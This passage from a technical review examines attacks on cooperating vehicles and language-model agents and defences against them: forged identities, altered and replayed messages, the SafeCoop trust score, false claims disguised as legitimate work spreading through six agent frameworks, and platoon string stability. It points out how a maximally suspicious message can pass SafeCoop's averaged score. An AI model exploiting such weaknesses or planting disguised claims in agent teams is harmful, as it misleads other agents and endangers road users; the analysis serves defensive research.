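The score rose from 30.31 with no forged vehicles to 35.13 with three and 37.78 with ten, then fell to 35.51 with twenty, even though forged identities should have made the altered content more convincing. Gao and colleagues suspected that longer input lets the model do more computation before it answers. They tested this by giving cars without cooperation strings of meaningless dots in place of messages. With 4,096 characters of dots, the score rose from 34.72 to 40.02.

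This result makes the rest of the study harder to interpret. If the explanation is right, as much as a quarter of the 21-point benefit of cooperation might come from the length of the messages rather than their content. If it is wrong, a five-point difference can arise by chance, and the study gives no margins of error to rule this out. In both cases, the 4.4-point gap between altered content and no cooperation is too small to support a conclusion. The fall from 55.94 to 30.31 is much larger and harder to dismiss.

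### The defence, step by step

The defence in *SafeCoop* gives each sender a score from 1 to 5 and ignores those that score too high. Gao and colleagues call it a trust score, but a higher number means more suspicion.

In the first step, a language model checks the content of a message. It picks out the parts that could contain harmful information or malicious intent, scores each one, and keeps the highest score.

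The second step translates the sender's description into the receiving car's perspective and asks a model whether the car's front camera image contradicts it. The model is instructed to judge only the area that both cars can see. This is sensible, but it means that if a van blocks the receiving car's view, this step can't catch a false report of a pedestrian behind it.

In the third step, the defence compares the sender with the majority of all senders, with the ego vehicle's own description of the scene, and with the sender's own earlier messages, then averages the three results.

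The last step combines the results:

$$s = \frac{s_{\text{content}} + s_{\text{view}} + s_{\text{senders}}}{3}$$

If *s* is above 2.5, the car ignores the sender. Gao and colleagues keep the highest score within the content check so that one dangerous statement is enough to flag a sender. They do not discuss that averaging this score with the other two can still let such a statement through. If the content check gives the maximum of 5 and the other two steps find nothing and give 1, the combined score is 7/3, or 2.33, and the car accepts the message.

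Even so, the defence recovered most of the lost performance when the content was false. It raised the driving score from 30.31 to 51.27 under altered content, recovering 82% of the loss relative to undisturbed cooperation, and from 35.13 to 52.62 when forged identities were added. It recovered only 29% of the loss from delayed or repeated messages, raising the score from 42.30 to 46.26. Gao and colleagues did not measure driving with the defence under message loss, since a filter cannot restore a message that never arrived.

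The study measures detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged senders that were compromised with the share of compromised senders that the defence flagged. If both shares are two thirds, F1 is 67%. The defence scored 62% when content was altered, 67% when identities were forged as well, 51% when messages were lost and 33% when they were delayed or repeated. The study does not report the two shares separately, so readers cannot tell whether the defence mostly missed compromised senders or mostly flagged uncompromised ones.

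Adding the steps one at a time shows where the benefit comes from:

| Steps in use | Delayed or repeated: driving score | F1 | Altered and forged: driving score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.30 | – | 35.13 | – |
| Content check | 41.00 | 14.7% | 49.29 | 55.2% |
| With own view added | 45.19 | 28.6% | 51.78 | 62.1% |
| With other senders added | 46.26 | 33.4% | 52.62 | 67.3% |

The first step alone accounts for four fifths of the gain against false content, probably because many of the false messages in the test were invented emergencies or improper instructions, which a language model can recognise by reading them. Reading would not expose the wrong position from the car with the dirty camera, because it would look like any other position. The comparison between senders adds about one point to the driving score in each case, which could easily be chance. Collisions with vehicles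 rose from 0.43 to 0.65 per kilometre between the first row of the defence and the last.

Delayed messages get past the content check because they were accurate when sent and are only out of date. Gao and colleagues attribute the poor detection to language models' limited ability to reason about time. Ordinary protocols handle this problem well. Sabet's drones rejected all of about 161,000 replayed messages by comparing sequence numbers and expiry times. Gao and colleagues recommend such checks, but their own defence looks for signs of age in what the message describes. A car would do better to check the timestamp first and use the language model only for what that check cannot settle.

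### The time the simulator does not charge for

The defence's computing time does not affect these driving scores, since the simulator waits for the models. Gao and colleagues report how long the defence takes with six different models, together with its F1 score against altered content from forged identities. The last column adds how far a car travels in that time at 50 kilometres an hour:

| Model running the defence | F1 | Computing time | Distance travelled |
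|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 6.9% | 1.01 s | 14 m |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.5% | 0.73 s | 10 m |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 51.4% | 2.81 s | 39 m |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.3% | 0.98 s | 14 m |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.5% | 3.10 s | 43 m |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.7% | 0.74 s | 10 m |

Gao and colleagues put the real-time requirement at 20 to 500 milliseconds, and none of the six models meets it, even before adding the time the driving model needs for its own decision. The recovery to 51.27 therefore shows that the defence can tell good messages from bad ones often enough to be useful if delay is ignored. It is unclear whether it would help a moving car, because a filter that delays every message by a second makes accurate warnings arrive late.

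Newer models have superseded all six, and there appears to be no published repeat of the experiment with current ones. The LAST-V2X tests are more recent, but they use messages with fixed fields. Current models seem likely to detect better, given that F1 ranged from 7% to 75% depending only on the model. They need not be slower, because the most accurate of the six was also nearly the fastest.

However, these good results may depend on the defender having the stronger model. In the main experiments, the defender used GPT-4.1, while the false content came from the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. When the defender also used GPT-4.1-mini, F1 fell to 14.5%. As language models improve, attackers will have access to the better models too.

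### Agreement between senders

A receiver that cannot verify a report can check whether other senders confirm it. If one of three senders is wrong, a majority vote gives the correct result by two to one. But if the wrong sender can appear as three vehicles, the false report gets three votes and the correct one gets two.

To protect drivers' privacy, cars use temporary certificates that do not reveal the car's identity. 5GAA describes how a device that holds several valid certificates at once can pass for several vehicles. Issuers can counter this by making sure that a car never has more than one valid certificate at a time, and manufacturers can lock the signing keys in secure hardware. When several issuers serve the same roads, they have to coordinate, or a car could collect a valid certificate from each.

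*SafeCoop* provides little evidence of how badly forged majorities damage such a check, because its majority comparison counts for only a ninth of the combined score. Raising that comparison from no suspicion to the maximum changes the total by only 0.44. This low weight keeps forged vehicles from voting out an honest car, but it also leaves honest cars little power to exclude a false one.

A majority of honest cars can also be wrong. If three cars approach the crossing and only one can see behind the van, a simple vote would discard the one report that matters. To avoid this, cars need to distinguish areas they can see are empty from areas they cannot see. In the defence by Zhang and colleagues, each car shares a map that marks every patch of ground as free, occupied or unknown. A receiver looks for patches that one car marks free and another marks occupied, then merges the maps and checks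 the detected objects against them. The method caught 91.5% of fabrications with a false alarm rate of about 3%. It works only where at least one honest car can see the spot, so it cannot check a suspect car's report about an area that no other car can see.

A receiver can run many useful checks on a single sender without confirmation from another source. ETSI lists dozens, including whether the sender's position changes in line with its speed, whether it claims to be inside a building, whether its claims match the receiver's own radar, and whether a car that warns of bad weather slows down itself. These checks need only simple arithmetic, whereas a language model would take seconds, but they apply to numbers and known types of event, not to a remark that a pedestrian "may hesitate". ETSI is less favourable towards schemes in which vehicles formally agree on an event before acting, because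 the current ones need many rounds of messages and do not fit the existing warning protocol.

A car that detects a suspicious sender can report it to a central authority, which may withdraw the sender's certificates. The car does not wait for the authority's decision, and it may send the report only when it next has a connection, so the process protects later road users but not the car now approaching the crossing. 5GAA warns of false accusations, whether from an imperfect detector or from someone using several identities to discredit a victim. An honest car that loses its certificates can no longer send warnings that others will accept.

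## Errors that spread through agents' reasoning

An agent that accepts a false message uses it in its own reasoning and may then pass it on as its own. Cars spread errors this way mainly through their actions, while language-model agents, which most of the research covers, spread them in words.

A language-model agent works from its context, the text it reads before writing. The context holds instructions, documents and other agents' messages, and a false statement in it looks much like the true ones. If the agent relies on a false statement from another agent's message, it repeats the statement in its own output, perhaps as a line in a plan. A third agent that reads both the message and the plan then has two apparent sources for the claim, although there is only one.

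In one case from *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), two agents had to agree on a route through a seven-by-seven street map, but only the second agent's copy showed the walls. The second agent swapped rows and columns when it listed the walls, placing six where its own map had none. The first agent corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, so the false walls shaped the agreed route. As with the pedestrian behind the van, the receiver needed the message because it could not see the obstacles itself.

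### When a wrong message replaces a right answer

In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether having good evidence of its own protects an agent from another agent's errors. They used pairs of models. The first model drafted an answer, and the second received the draft along with the passages or database description needed to answer correctly. They ran five sets of questions with five receiving models, and compared each receiver's answers with and without the draft.

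The receivers could answer 2,667 of the questions correctly without help. After reading the draft, they got 297 of these wrong (11.1%), and in the worst combination of model and task they got 32% wrong. These percentages include questions on which the draft was right, so the error rate when the draft was wrong is higher. In 77 of the 82 cases that the researchers examined closely, the receiver had switched to the draft's wrong answer.

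The obvious remedies did little. Neither labelling the draft as unverified tool output nor telling the receiver to put the evidence first made a measurable difference. Having the receiver answer before it saw the draft did not protect it either. Step-by-step reasoning helped some models and hurt others. In the reasoning the researchers read, receivers often cited the right passage but still gave the draft's answer.

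Removing correct drafts lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points, so a filter has to be good at telling wrong drafts from correct ones. On one task, filtering helped only if at least 66% of the removed drafts were wrong, and on another the threshold was 94%.

### What goes wrong in whole systems

The best-known catalogue of failures in groups of language-model agents is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built it from traces, the full records of what agents wrote and did during a task. Their dataset has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, which are software packages for running several agents together. They sort the failures into 14 modes in three groups:

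| Group | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), departing from the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) |
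| Checking of the result | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Human experts developed the categories and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 when they labelled the same traces separately. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. A language model then labelled the full dataset, and its kappa against the experts was 0.77. That agreement is respectable, but imperfect enough that small differences between the shares are not very reliable. Older figures are still in use. For example, *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives 41.8, 36.9 and 21.3% for the three groups, from an earlier version with about 200 traces.

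The shares also depend on the kind of system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST is based on agents that share a workspace and a coordinating program. Three of its failure modes (repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations) do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. These three modes make up about a fifth of the failures in the table.

MAST has a failure mode for ignoring another agent's input but none for wrongly believing it, so errors that spread are classified under other headings. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two examples from agents that estimated probabilities together. In one group, mutual criticism weakened a correct minority view, which the paper classifies as a breakdown between agents. In the other, later agents in a chain stated a confident probability without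 checking whether earlier agents had found any real evidence, which the paper classifies as poor checking. MAST's categories describe how agents' work fails but give little information about how far a false claim spreads.

### A model of how a claim spreads

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model much like those for epidemics to track how one false claim spreads through a group of agents over several rounds of messages.

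They begin with a graph of who reads whom, written as a table *A*. The entry *a*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s output and 0 if it does not. Each agent has a probability *s*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) of having adopted the claim at round *t*, where adopting means stating the claim or relying on it. The adoption probability β is the chance that one adopter's message wins over one reader in one round. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an adopter drops the claim in a round, for whatever reason. The update rule is

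$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \big(1-s_i(t)\big)\Big[1-\prod_{j}\big(1-\beta\,a_{ij}\,s_j(t)\big)\Big]$$

The first term covers an agent that already holds the claim and keeps it, and the second covers an agent that does not yet hold it. Each factor in the product is the chance that one message fails to persuade, so the product is the chance that all of them fail, and the square bracket is the chance that at least one succeeds. With β at 0.37, one adopter persuades a reader 37% of the time, and three adopters together do so 75% of the time.

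While few agents hold the claim, the rule simplifies to multiplication by a fixed table:

$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \big((1-\delta)I + \beta A\big)\,\mathbf{s}(t)$$

Here *I* leaves each agent's own value in place. In the long run this multiplies adoption by 1 − δ + βρ(*A*) per round, so the claim grows if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

The graph's spectral radius, ρ(*A*), is the largest absolute value of the eigenvalues of *A*. It is also the factor by which the number of routes a statement could take through the group eventually grows, on average, with each extra step. If five agents all read each other, every route can continue to four others, so the radius is 4. If four workers exchange messages only with a coordinator, routes fan out to four workers and then return to the coordinator, so the number of routes quadruples every two steps and the radius is 2. In a one-way chain, every route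 ends at the last agent, so the radius is 0.

Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 for groups they call decentralised, in which every agent reads every other agent. With five agents, βρ is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, far above δ, and the early growth factor is 1 − 0.025 + 1.48, or about 2.5 per round. If one agent starts out certain of the claim, the full update rule gives an expected 2.5 adopters after one round, 3.9 after two, 4.6 after three and 4.8 after four. Growth slows because fewer agents are left to adopt the claim.

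### Where the growth condition fails

In Xie and colleagues' one-way chain of five agents, adoption reached 92%, though under the condition the claim should have faded. A one-way chain has a spectral radius ρ of 0, so βρ is 0 whatever β is.

The paper does not discuss the contradiction. It fits the full update rule closely to the chain, with β = 0.92 and δ = 0.005. If the first agent starts out certain of the claim, these values give an average adoption of 93% after four rounds, so the rule itself works well for chains. The problem is the shortcut condition. It correctly implies that the claim eventually fades from a chain, but with δ at 0.005, an agent that nobody re-persuades still has an even chance of holding the claim after about 138 rounds, long after the job has ended.

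The condition also distinguishes between networks less finely than it seems to. A graph of this kind has a spectral radius of 0 if it contains no loops and at least 1 if it contains any. Since β was larger than δ in every fit that Xie and colleagues report, the condition depends only on whether any agent's output can return to that agent. They describe their risk measure, βρ/δ, as a heuristic and not a calibrated predictor, which seems fair.

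The good fits should also be read with caution. The "claim" in these runs was a meaningless random codeword, and an agent counted as an adopter if its output contained that exact codeword. This tests how text gets copied, which is only part of how a false belief spreads. For each structure, Xie and colleagues ran 20 trials of five rounds, started every agent in the model at the average adoption seen in the first round, and chose β and δ to match the remaining four rounds. Two adjustable numbers can fairly easily match four points on a rising curve. When they fitted the rule to records of real attacks, the typical error grew from a few percentage points to about 17.

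The model assumes that each message is an independent attempt to persuade, even when three agents are repeating the same source. It also tracks only a single false claim and leaves out the spread of a competing true one. Correction appears only as the constant δ, so the model cannot show when a group would correct its own mistake.

### Planted errors in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues next tested teams of three or four agents in six common frameworks. In one experiment they put an outdated notice about a data source into the instructions of the agent that starts the work. In another they sent a single false message disguised, as an attacker might do, as a legitimate part of the job.

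| Framework | Who reads whom | Agents adopting the notice | Runs with a corrupted result after a disguised message |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 100% | 94.4% |
| LangGraph | Star | 100% | 99.7% |
| CrewAI | Star | 100% | 42.2% |
| AutoGen | Everyone reads everyone | 100% | 98.6% |
| CAMEL | Everyone reads everyone | 100% | 99.7% |

Some of these teams included a reviewer, but it did not reliably stop errors from spreading. However, the first experiment makes it easy for agents to adopt errors, because they are supposed to follow their instructions.

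Undisguised false messages nearly always failed. The main exception was MetaGPT on multi-step calculation problems, where the claim corrupted 46.7% of results. The same networks passed on almost all disguised false messages, so β depends heavily on how credible a claim looks. CrewAI and LangGraph are both star networks but also gave very different results, which Xie and colleagues attribute to how each framework routes and reuses messages.

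An ordinary mistake probably falls somewhere in between, because nobody has disguised it but it appears in a teammate's normal work. These experiments cannot confirm this, since the researchers planted every error.

How far an error spreads also depends on where it enters. In the two star frameworks, a false claim that started with the coordinator reached every agent. One that started with a worker reached 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph, because it could spread only if the coordinator adopted it.

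Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct as work builds on them. This is plausible, since a late correction has to undo not just one sentence but also the design and code based on it, but their evidence is weaker. They count the rounds of polluted work produced before someone intervenes, which rose from 1.0 when the intervention came at step 2 to 3.9 when it came at step 6. That number would rise even if late corrections were as easy as early ones.

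### Tracing claims to their source

Their defence screens every message between agents. A language model splits each message into individual claims, and a smaller model compares each claim with a record of confirmed claims and their sources. The system passes on claims that follow from the record and sends contradicted ones back to the sender with the conflicting evidence. After a limited number of retries, it drops a claim that the record still contradicts.

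Most of the difficulty comes from claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. The "speed" setting passes them on with a warning label and does not treat them as confirmed. The "balanced" setting checks those from influential agents, such as a coordinator, and the "strict" setting checks them all. The checks use a language model and a knowledge base that the researchers built.

| Defence | Runs without a corrupted result | Runs with a usable, uncorrupted result | Tokens per usable run | Time per usable run |
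|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 s |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 s |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 s |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 s |

Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and they largely determine its cost. In a separate comparison, runs without any defence used about 7,400 tokens and took 41 seconds, but only 2.2% avoided corruption. Even the speed setting therefore costs roughly three times as much as running without a defence and takes more than three times as long.

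The figure of at least 89% is an average over three frameworks and three kinds of false message, including undisguised messages, which usually fail even without the defence. With disguised messages alone, the averages are 86, 90 and 93%. The weakest result was 58.3%, for LangGraph on the speed setting. The defence also needs something to check against, and other work may lack a knowledge base that covers its questions as well as this one covers the test questions.

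When Xie and colleagues left the screening on but stopped the system from withholding or returning claims, only 3.1% of runs avoided corruption, and each run used about 35,000 tokens. Labelling a claim as doubtful does little if the next agent can still build on it, which fits with Gong and colleagues' finding on warning labels.

In the defended LangGraph runs, the speed setting cut the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.07 and average adoption from 80% to 18%. The growth condition still held, since βρ exceeded δ by 0.12, but an error growing by 12% a round does not spread far in a short job. The speed of spread and the number of rounds matter more here than whether a group is above the threshold.

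### Agreement that proves little

People tend to trust an answer more when several agents give it, and sometimes this is justified. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a company that sells agent software, calculates that a majority vote among five agents cuts a 5% error rate to about 0.1% if the agents make their mistakes independently.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two ways agents can lose their independence. Agents built on similar models may share a mistake from the start, or they may move towards what the others seem to believe. In the second case, each agent that changes its view adds to the apparent majority, which makes the next agent more likely to change too.

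*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that models' answers can converge without becoming much more accurate. Small models estimated quantities that are hard to look up, first alone and then in debate. Single answers were typically off by a factor of about 190. Combining five separate answers reduced this to about 180, and debate reduced it to about 170 but took fifteen times as much computation as a single answer. On one set of questions, debate reduced the differences between the agents' answers by 84% but the error by only 5.5%. Debate helped eight of 15 models and harmed four.

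The same study also had agents revise their answers without seeing anyone else's, and on one set of questions they improved about as much as when they saw other agents' answers. The small gain seems to have come from revising, while seeing other answers produced the agreement. An observer who took the growing agreement as a sign of progress would have been badly misled.

Giving the final decision to a separate model does not necessarily help. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), five agents read material that led them towards false rumours. By majority vote, they accepted 60 to 75% of the rumours, depending on the model. A separate judge model, which could read the original material as well as the five agents' reports, still accepted 58 to 70%.

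### Who should read whom

If reading each other spreads errors, a designer might limit who reads whom. Published tests disagree about which structure is best.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each team structure amplified the agents' own mistakes relative to a single agent, across 260 combinations of model, task and team. *MedSentry* (Chen, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) replaced one of five medical agents with a harmful one and scored the safety of the group's answers. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) tracked false claims in systems under attack, and *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulated populations of 10,000 agents.

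| Study | Best structure | Worst structure |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Central coordinator (errors × 4.4) | Separate agents that do not communicate (× 17.2) |
| Chen and colleagues | Decentralised | Shared pool of messages |
| *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* | Ring, where agents read only their neighbours | Network with a few highly connected hubs |
| *Network Topology Does Not Matter* | Connectivity did not explain the outcome | Connectivity did not explain the outcome |

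Where an error starts and whether the coordinator checks it explain much of the conflict between the first and third rows. A coordinator that checks its workers' results can stop their mistakes, as in Kim and colleagues' central teams. But a coordinator that makes an error, or passes one on unchecked, spreads it to every agent at once. Both effects appeared in each of the two star frameworks, where errors from the coordinator reached all agents and errors from workers reached few.

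Isolating agents, the simplest remedy, can leave their errors uncorrected. Kim and colleagues' separate agents could not mislead each other, but nobody caught their individual mistakes, which went straight into the final result. Decentralised teams, whose agents did communicate, amplified errors by a factor of 7.8. However, error amplification did not predict a team's performance once the researchers accounted for other features of its coordination.

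The large simulation suggests that the model the agents run on can matter more than the network connecting them. Agent populations running four of the eight models became confident in false claims, and network connectivity did not explain which ones did. This result is hard to reconcile with a theory based on the spectral radius, unless β varies so much between models that it outweighs the effect of the graph.

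Cutting links also hinders corrections, which travel along the same links. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) therefore treats design as a search for a graph that is connected enough to give reliable answers but not so connected that errors spread widely. Such a graph may not exist for some groups.

### When other agents correct a mistake

Messages between agents also correct errors, and in some groups they correct more than they introduce. Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, removed or scrambled single messages and checked how the receiver's answer changed. For one small model, Qwen3-4B, 5.7% of messages corrected an answer and 1.2% introduced an error. For another, Gemma-3-4B, messages lowered accuracy on average. A design that works well with one model may therefore do harm when that model is replaced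 with another.

Gong and colleagues found that a message helps most when the receiver would have failed without it, and that even some wrong drafts help in that case. On one set of questions, with a stronger model as the sender, wrong drafts raised accuracy by 19 points on questions the receiver could not answer alone, mostly because the sender's reasoning included the right answer before reaching a wrong conclusion. Wrong drafts lowered accuracy by 23 points on questions the receiver could answer alone, though that figure is based on only 18 questions. With good evidence available, gains and losses across all the experiments roughly cancelled out.

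Whether a team outperforms a single agent also depends on the task. In Kim and colleagues' tests, teams did better than single agents at financial analysis, by 81% with a coordinator and 75% without one, because agents could study revenue, costs and the market separately and then combine their findings. In a planning game where each step depended on the last, every team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70%. Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Single agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so they may now exceed that rate on many tasks where a team once helped.

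Review helps if the reviewer checks the right thing. Cemri and colleagues saw fewer failures in frameworks with a dedicated checking agent, but many of the checks were shallow. One checker passed a chess program because the code compiled, without testing it against the rules of chess. In Xie and colleagues' tests, self-review worked well against plain false claims but did almost nothing against disguised ones, because the agent had no new information to check them with.

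In their last experiment, Gong and colleagues found that feedback on a wrong draft helped receivers most when it gave the exact location of the error. A general warning that the draft might contain a mistake helped a little, and pointing to the wrong place did not help at all. Giving the exact location requires a reviewer who has already found the error.

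## Control: how errors become motion, and the checks that limit them

A car's control layer turns estimates into braking or acceleration many times a second. Unlike a faulty draft, a faulty estimate can't be sent back by a reviewer before it is used.

A controller compares an estimate, such as the distance to the car ahead, with its target value, issues a command to reduce the difference, and then measures again. Brief random errors do little harm because they largely cancel out before a heavy vehicle changes speed. With a constant error, such as a sensor that overstates the gap by two metres, the controller keeps the car two metres too close. Even an accurate measurement can make the car alternate between braking and accelerating if it arrives late, because the car brakes after the need has passed and then has to speed up again.

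### One car's braking is the next car's input

When cars drive in a line, or platoon, their control loops are coupled because each car reacts to the one ahead. A controller that works well behind a steady leader can still make driving worse for the cars behind it.

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) uses the following car's own sensors to measure the distance and speed of the car ahead. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds the acceleration that the car ahead transmits by radio, so the following car can detect braking before the gap has noticeably shrunk. Both usually aim for a constant time gap, which means the target distance is a fixed standstill distance plus the distance the following car travels in a set time.

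Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2024), in *Benefits of V2V communication in connected and autonomous vehicles*, call a car's deviation from this target its spacing error, δ. They relate each car's error to that of the car ahead:

$$\delta_i(s) = H(s)\,\delta_{i-1}(s)$$

At each frequency ω, the size of *H* is the gain, the factor by which an oscillation grows or shrinks from one car to the next. The line is string stable if no disturbance grows on its way back, which means that the gain is at most 1 at every frequency:

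$$\max_{\omega}\,|H(j\omega)| \le 1$$

The gain matters at every frequency because a line of vehicles can damp quick jolts and still amplify a slow surge. Gains multiply from one vehicle to the next. With a peak gain of 1.1, a disturbance at the worst frequency grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, over ten vehicles, so a spacing error of 2 metres becomes 5.2 metres. With a gain of 0.9, it would shrink to 0.7 metres.

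A test with only two cars could easily miss a 10% increase. Cars on the market have the problem too. The review *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes tests of seven models from two manufacturers, and all seven were string unstable.

Böhm, Schöneberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Variable Time Headway for Graceful Degradation* that string stability does not rule out collisions. The gain condition limits a disturbance's total energy, but a short spike can grow even while that energy shrinks. They therefore also require that the gap never fall below its fixed minimum as long as the cars ahead do not reverse.

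### How much distance the radio saves

For a car that listens to one predecessor, Ma and colleagues derive a lower limit on the time gap *h*:

$$h > \frac{2(\tau_0 + k_a \ell)}{1 + k_a}$$

Here τ₀ is the longest lag between a command and the car's response, ℓ is the radio delay, and *k*<sub>a</sub>, between 0 and 1, is the weight the controller gives to the reported acceleration. (A second limit, ℓ/2, matters only when the delay is several times the lag.) Setting *k*<sub>a</sub> to zero gives the limit for sensors alone, 2τ₀. With a lag of 0.5 seconds, the limits are:

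| Information used | Smallest time gap | Distance at 25 m/s, beyond the standstill distance |
|---|---|---|
| Own sensors only | 1.00 s | 25 m |
| Radio from one car ahead, 100 ms delay | 0.73 s | 18 m |
| Radio from three cars ahead, 100 ms delay | 0.35 s | 9 m |

In the first formula, the radio lowers the limit below the sensors-only limit only while the radio delay is shorter than the car's own lag. In this example, an acceleration report that arrives half a second late therefore saves no distance.

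Ma and colleagues simulated twelve followers behind a leader whose speed varied gently. When each car received radio data from one car ahead, the line was string stable at a gap of 0.75 seconds and unstable at 0.65. Their proof shows that the line can be string stable at gaps above the limit with suitable controller settings, but not that every shorter gap must fail. When cars received data from three cars ahead, errors grew between some neighbouring cars, because the first two followers had fewer than three cars ahead of them and the radio can pass their errors to cars further back.

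The exact limit depends on the vehicle and controller. *Impact of Communication Loss on MPC based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) puts the sensors-only limit at about 0.5 seconds for the system it analyses. *About string stability of a vehicle chain with unidirectional controller* (2018) proves that, for a broad class of controllers, radio cannot eliminate the need for a time gap.

The formula also assumes a fixed delay, but real delays vary. *Expected String Stability of Human-Led Vehicle Platoons under Stochastic Communication Delays* (2026) accounts for this by defining string stability as an average over random delays. This guarantee is weaker, because a platoon can meet it and still amplify a disturbance during a period of long delays. In the experiments of *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025), losses and delays increased once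 more than three vehicles shared the local network. The assumption of a short, steady delay may therefore be least reliable in long platoons, where growing disturbances do the most harm.

### Losing the radio at a short gap

If messages stop arriving, a car can fall back on its own sensors. Ma and colleagues' design allows a controller to go from using messages from three cars ahead to using messages from one, and then from none. But a gap that keeps the line stable with radio may be too short without it. At 25 metres a second, widening the gap from 0.75 seconds to 1 second adds 6.25 metres per car, so the last of twelve followers has to drop back 75 metres relative to the leader. Until the gaps have widened, the line can amplify disturbances. *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning at the Early Stage* (2025) describes this effect when a leader brakes hard in front of sensor-only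 cars at short gaps.

Earlier fallback methods kept the time gap fixed, according to *Adapting Time Headway in Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control to Network Reliability* (Alsuhaim, Rayamajhi and colleagues, 2021). *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Connected Autonomous Vehicles by Factoring Communication-Related Constraints* (2018) recommends the same gap for every controller, because switching between different gaps can itself start oscillations.

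Böhm and colleagues avoid an abrupt switch by widening the gap as the network gets worse. Each car has a response time, which is roughly how long it takes to match a speed change by the car ahead. With sensors alone, the time gap must equal this response time. To keep a shorter gap, the car follows an imaginary car whose speed is a weighted mix of the speeds of two cars ahead.

Suppose the response time is 1 second and every car keeps a gap of 0.75 seconds. The nearest car gets a weight of (2 × 0.75 − 1)/0.75, or two thirds, and the car in front of it gets one third. Radio delay adds to the response time, so a delay of 0.2 seconds changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.6. A delay of 0.5 seconds reduces the nearest car's weight to zero, and any longer delay forces the cars to widen their gaps.

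Böhm and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on small-scale vehicles. They have not yet developed a rule for distinguishing lasting network problems from brief ones. Their controller also regulates the distance to the imaginary car, so a large disturbance further ahead can change the real gap in unexpected ways.

### Controllers that expect missed detections

A car that falls back on its sensors depends on its perception, which may fail to detect the car ahead. Engineers can rarely write equations for what a neural network will detect, but they can measure how often it errs. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, therefore model the errors instead of the network:

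$$y = C_i x + D_i \omega$$

Here *x* is the car's true deviation from its target distance and speed, *y* is what the controller receives, and ω is random noise. The index *i* switches between normal operation and a missed detection, during which *C* removes the distance measurement. The switching follows a Markov chain, so the chance of a switch depends only on the current mode. In the simulations with few misses, the system lost the car ahead after 2 seconds on average and found it again after a quarter of a second, so the car ahead went undetected 11% of the time. In the harder simulations, it went undetected 43% of the time.

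The controller multiplies *y* by a gain *K*<sub>i</sub> that differs between the modes. It cannot correct the distance during a miss, so the error may grow, and corrections in normal operation have to make up for this. To check that they do, an engineer looks for positive definite matrices *P*<sub>i</sub> that satisfy the following condition in both modes:

$$(A + BK_iC_i)^{T}P_i + P_i(A + BK_iC_i) + \sum_j q_{ij}P_j < 0$$

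The matrices *A* and *B* describe how the car moves, and *P*<sub>i</sub> defines a weighted measure of its error. The first two terms give the change in that measure while the mode stays the same, and the sum adds the expected effect of switching modes at the rates *q*<sub>ij</sub>. If the condition holds, the average squared error stays bounded.

In the hardest test, with many misses and a leader that kept changing speed, Yan and colleagues' controller followed the leader stably. Three common alternatives lost stability, with collisions after about 4 and 7 seconds. The comparison favours their controller because the simulated errors came from the same kind of model they had used to design it.

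The guarantee assumes that engineers know the error rates in advance, but Yan and colleagues acknowledge that these can change with weather, traffic and light. It also requires the controller to detect a miss as it happens, because it has to choose between two gains. When the van hides the pedestrian, the controller receives no signal that anything is missing. A bound on the average error also allows rare large errors. If the average squared distance error is one square metre, the probability of an error of at least 5 metres at a given moment could be as high as 4%.

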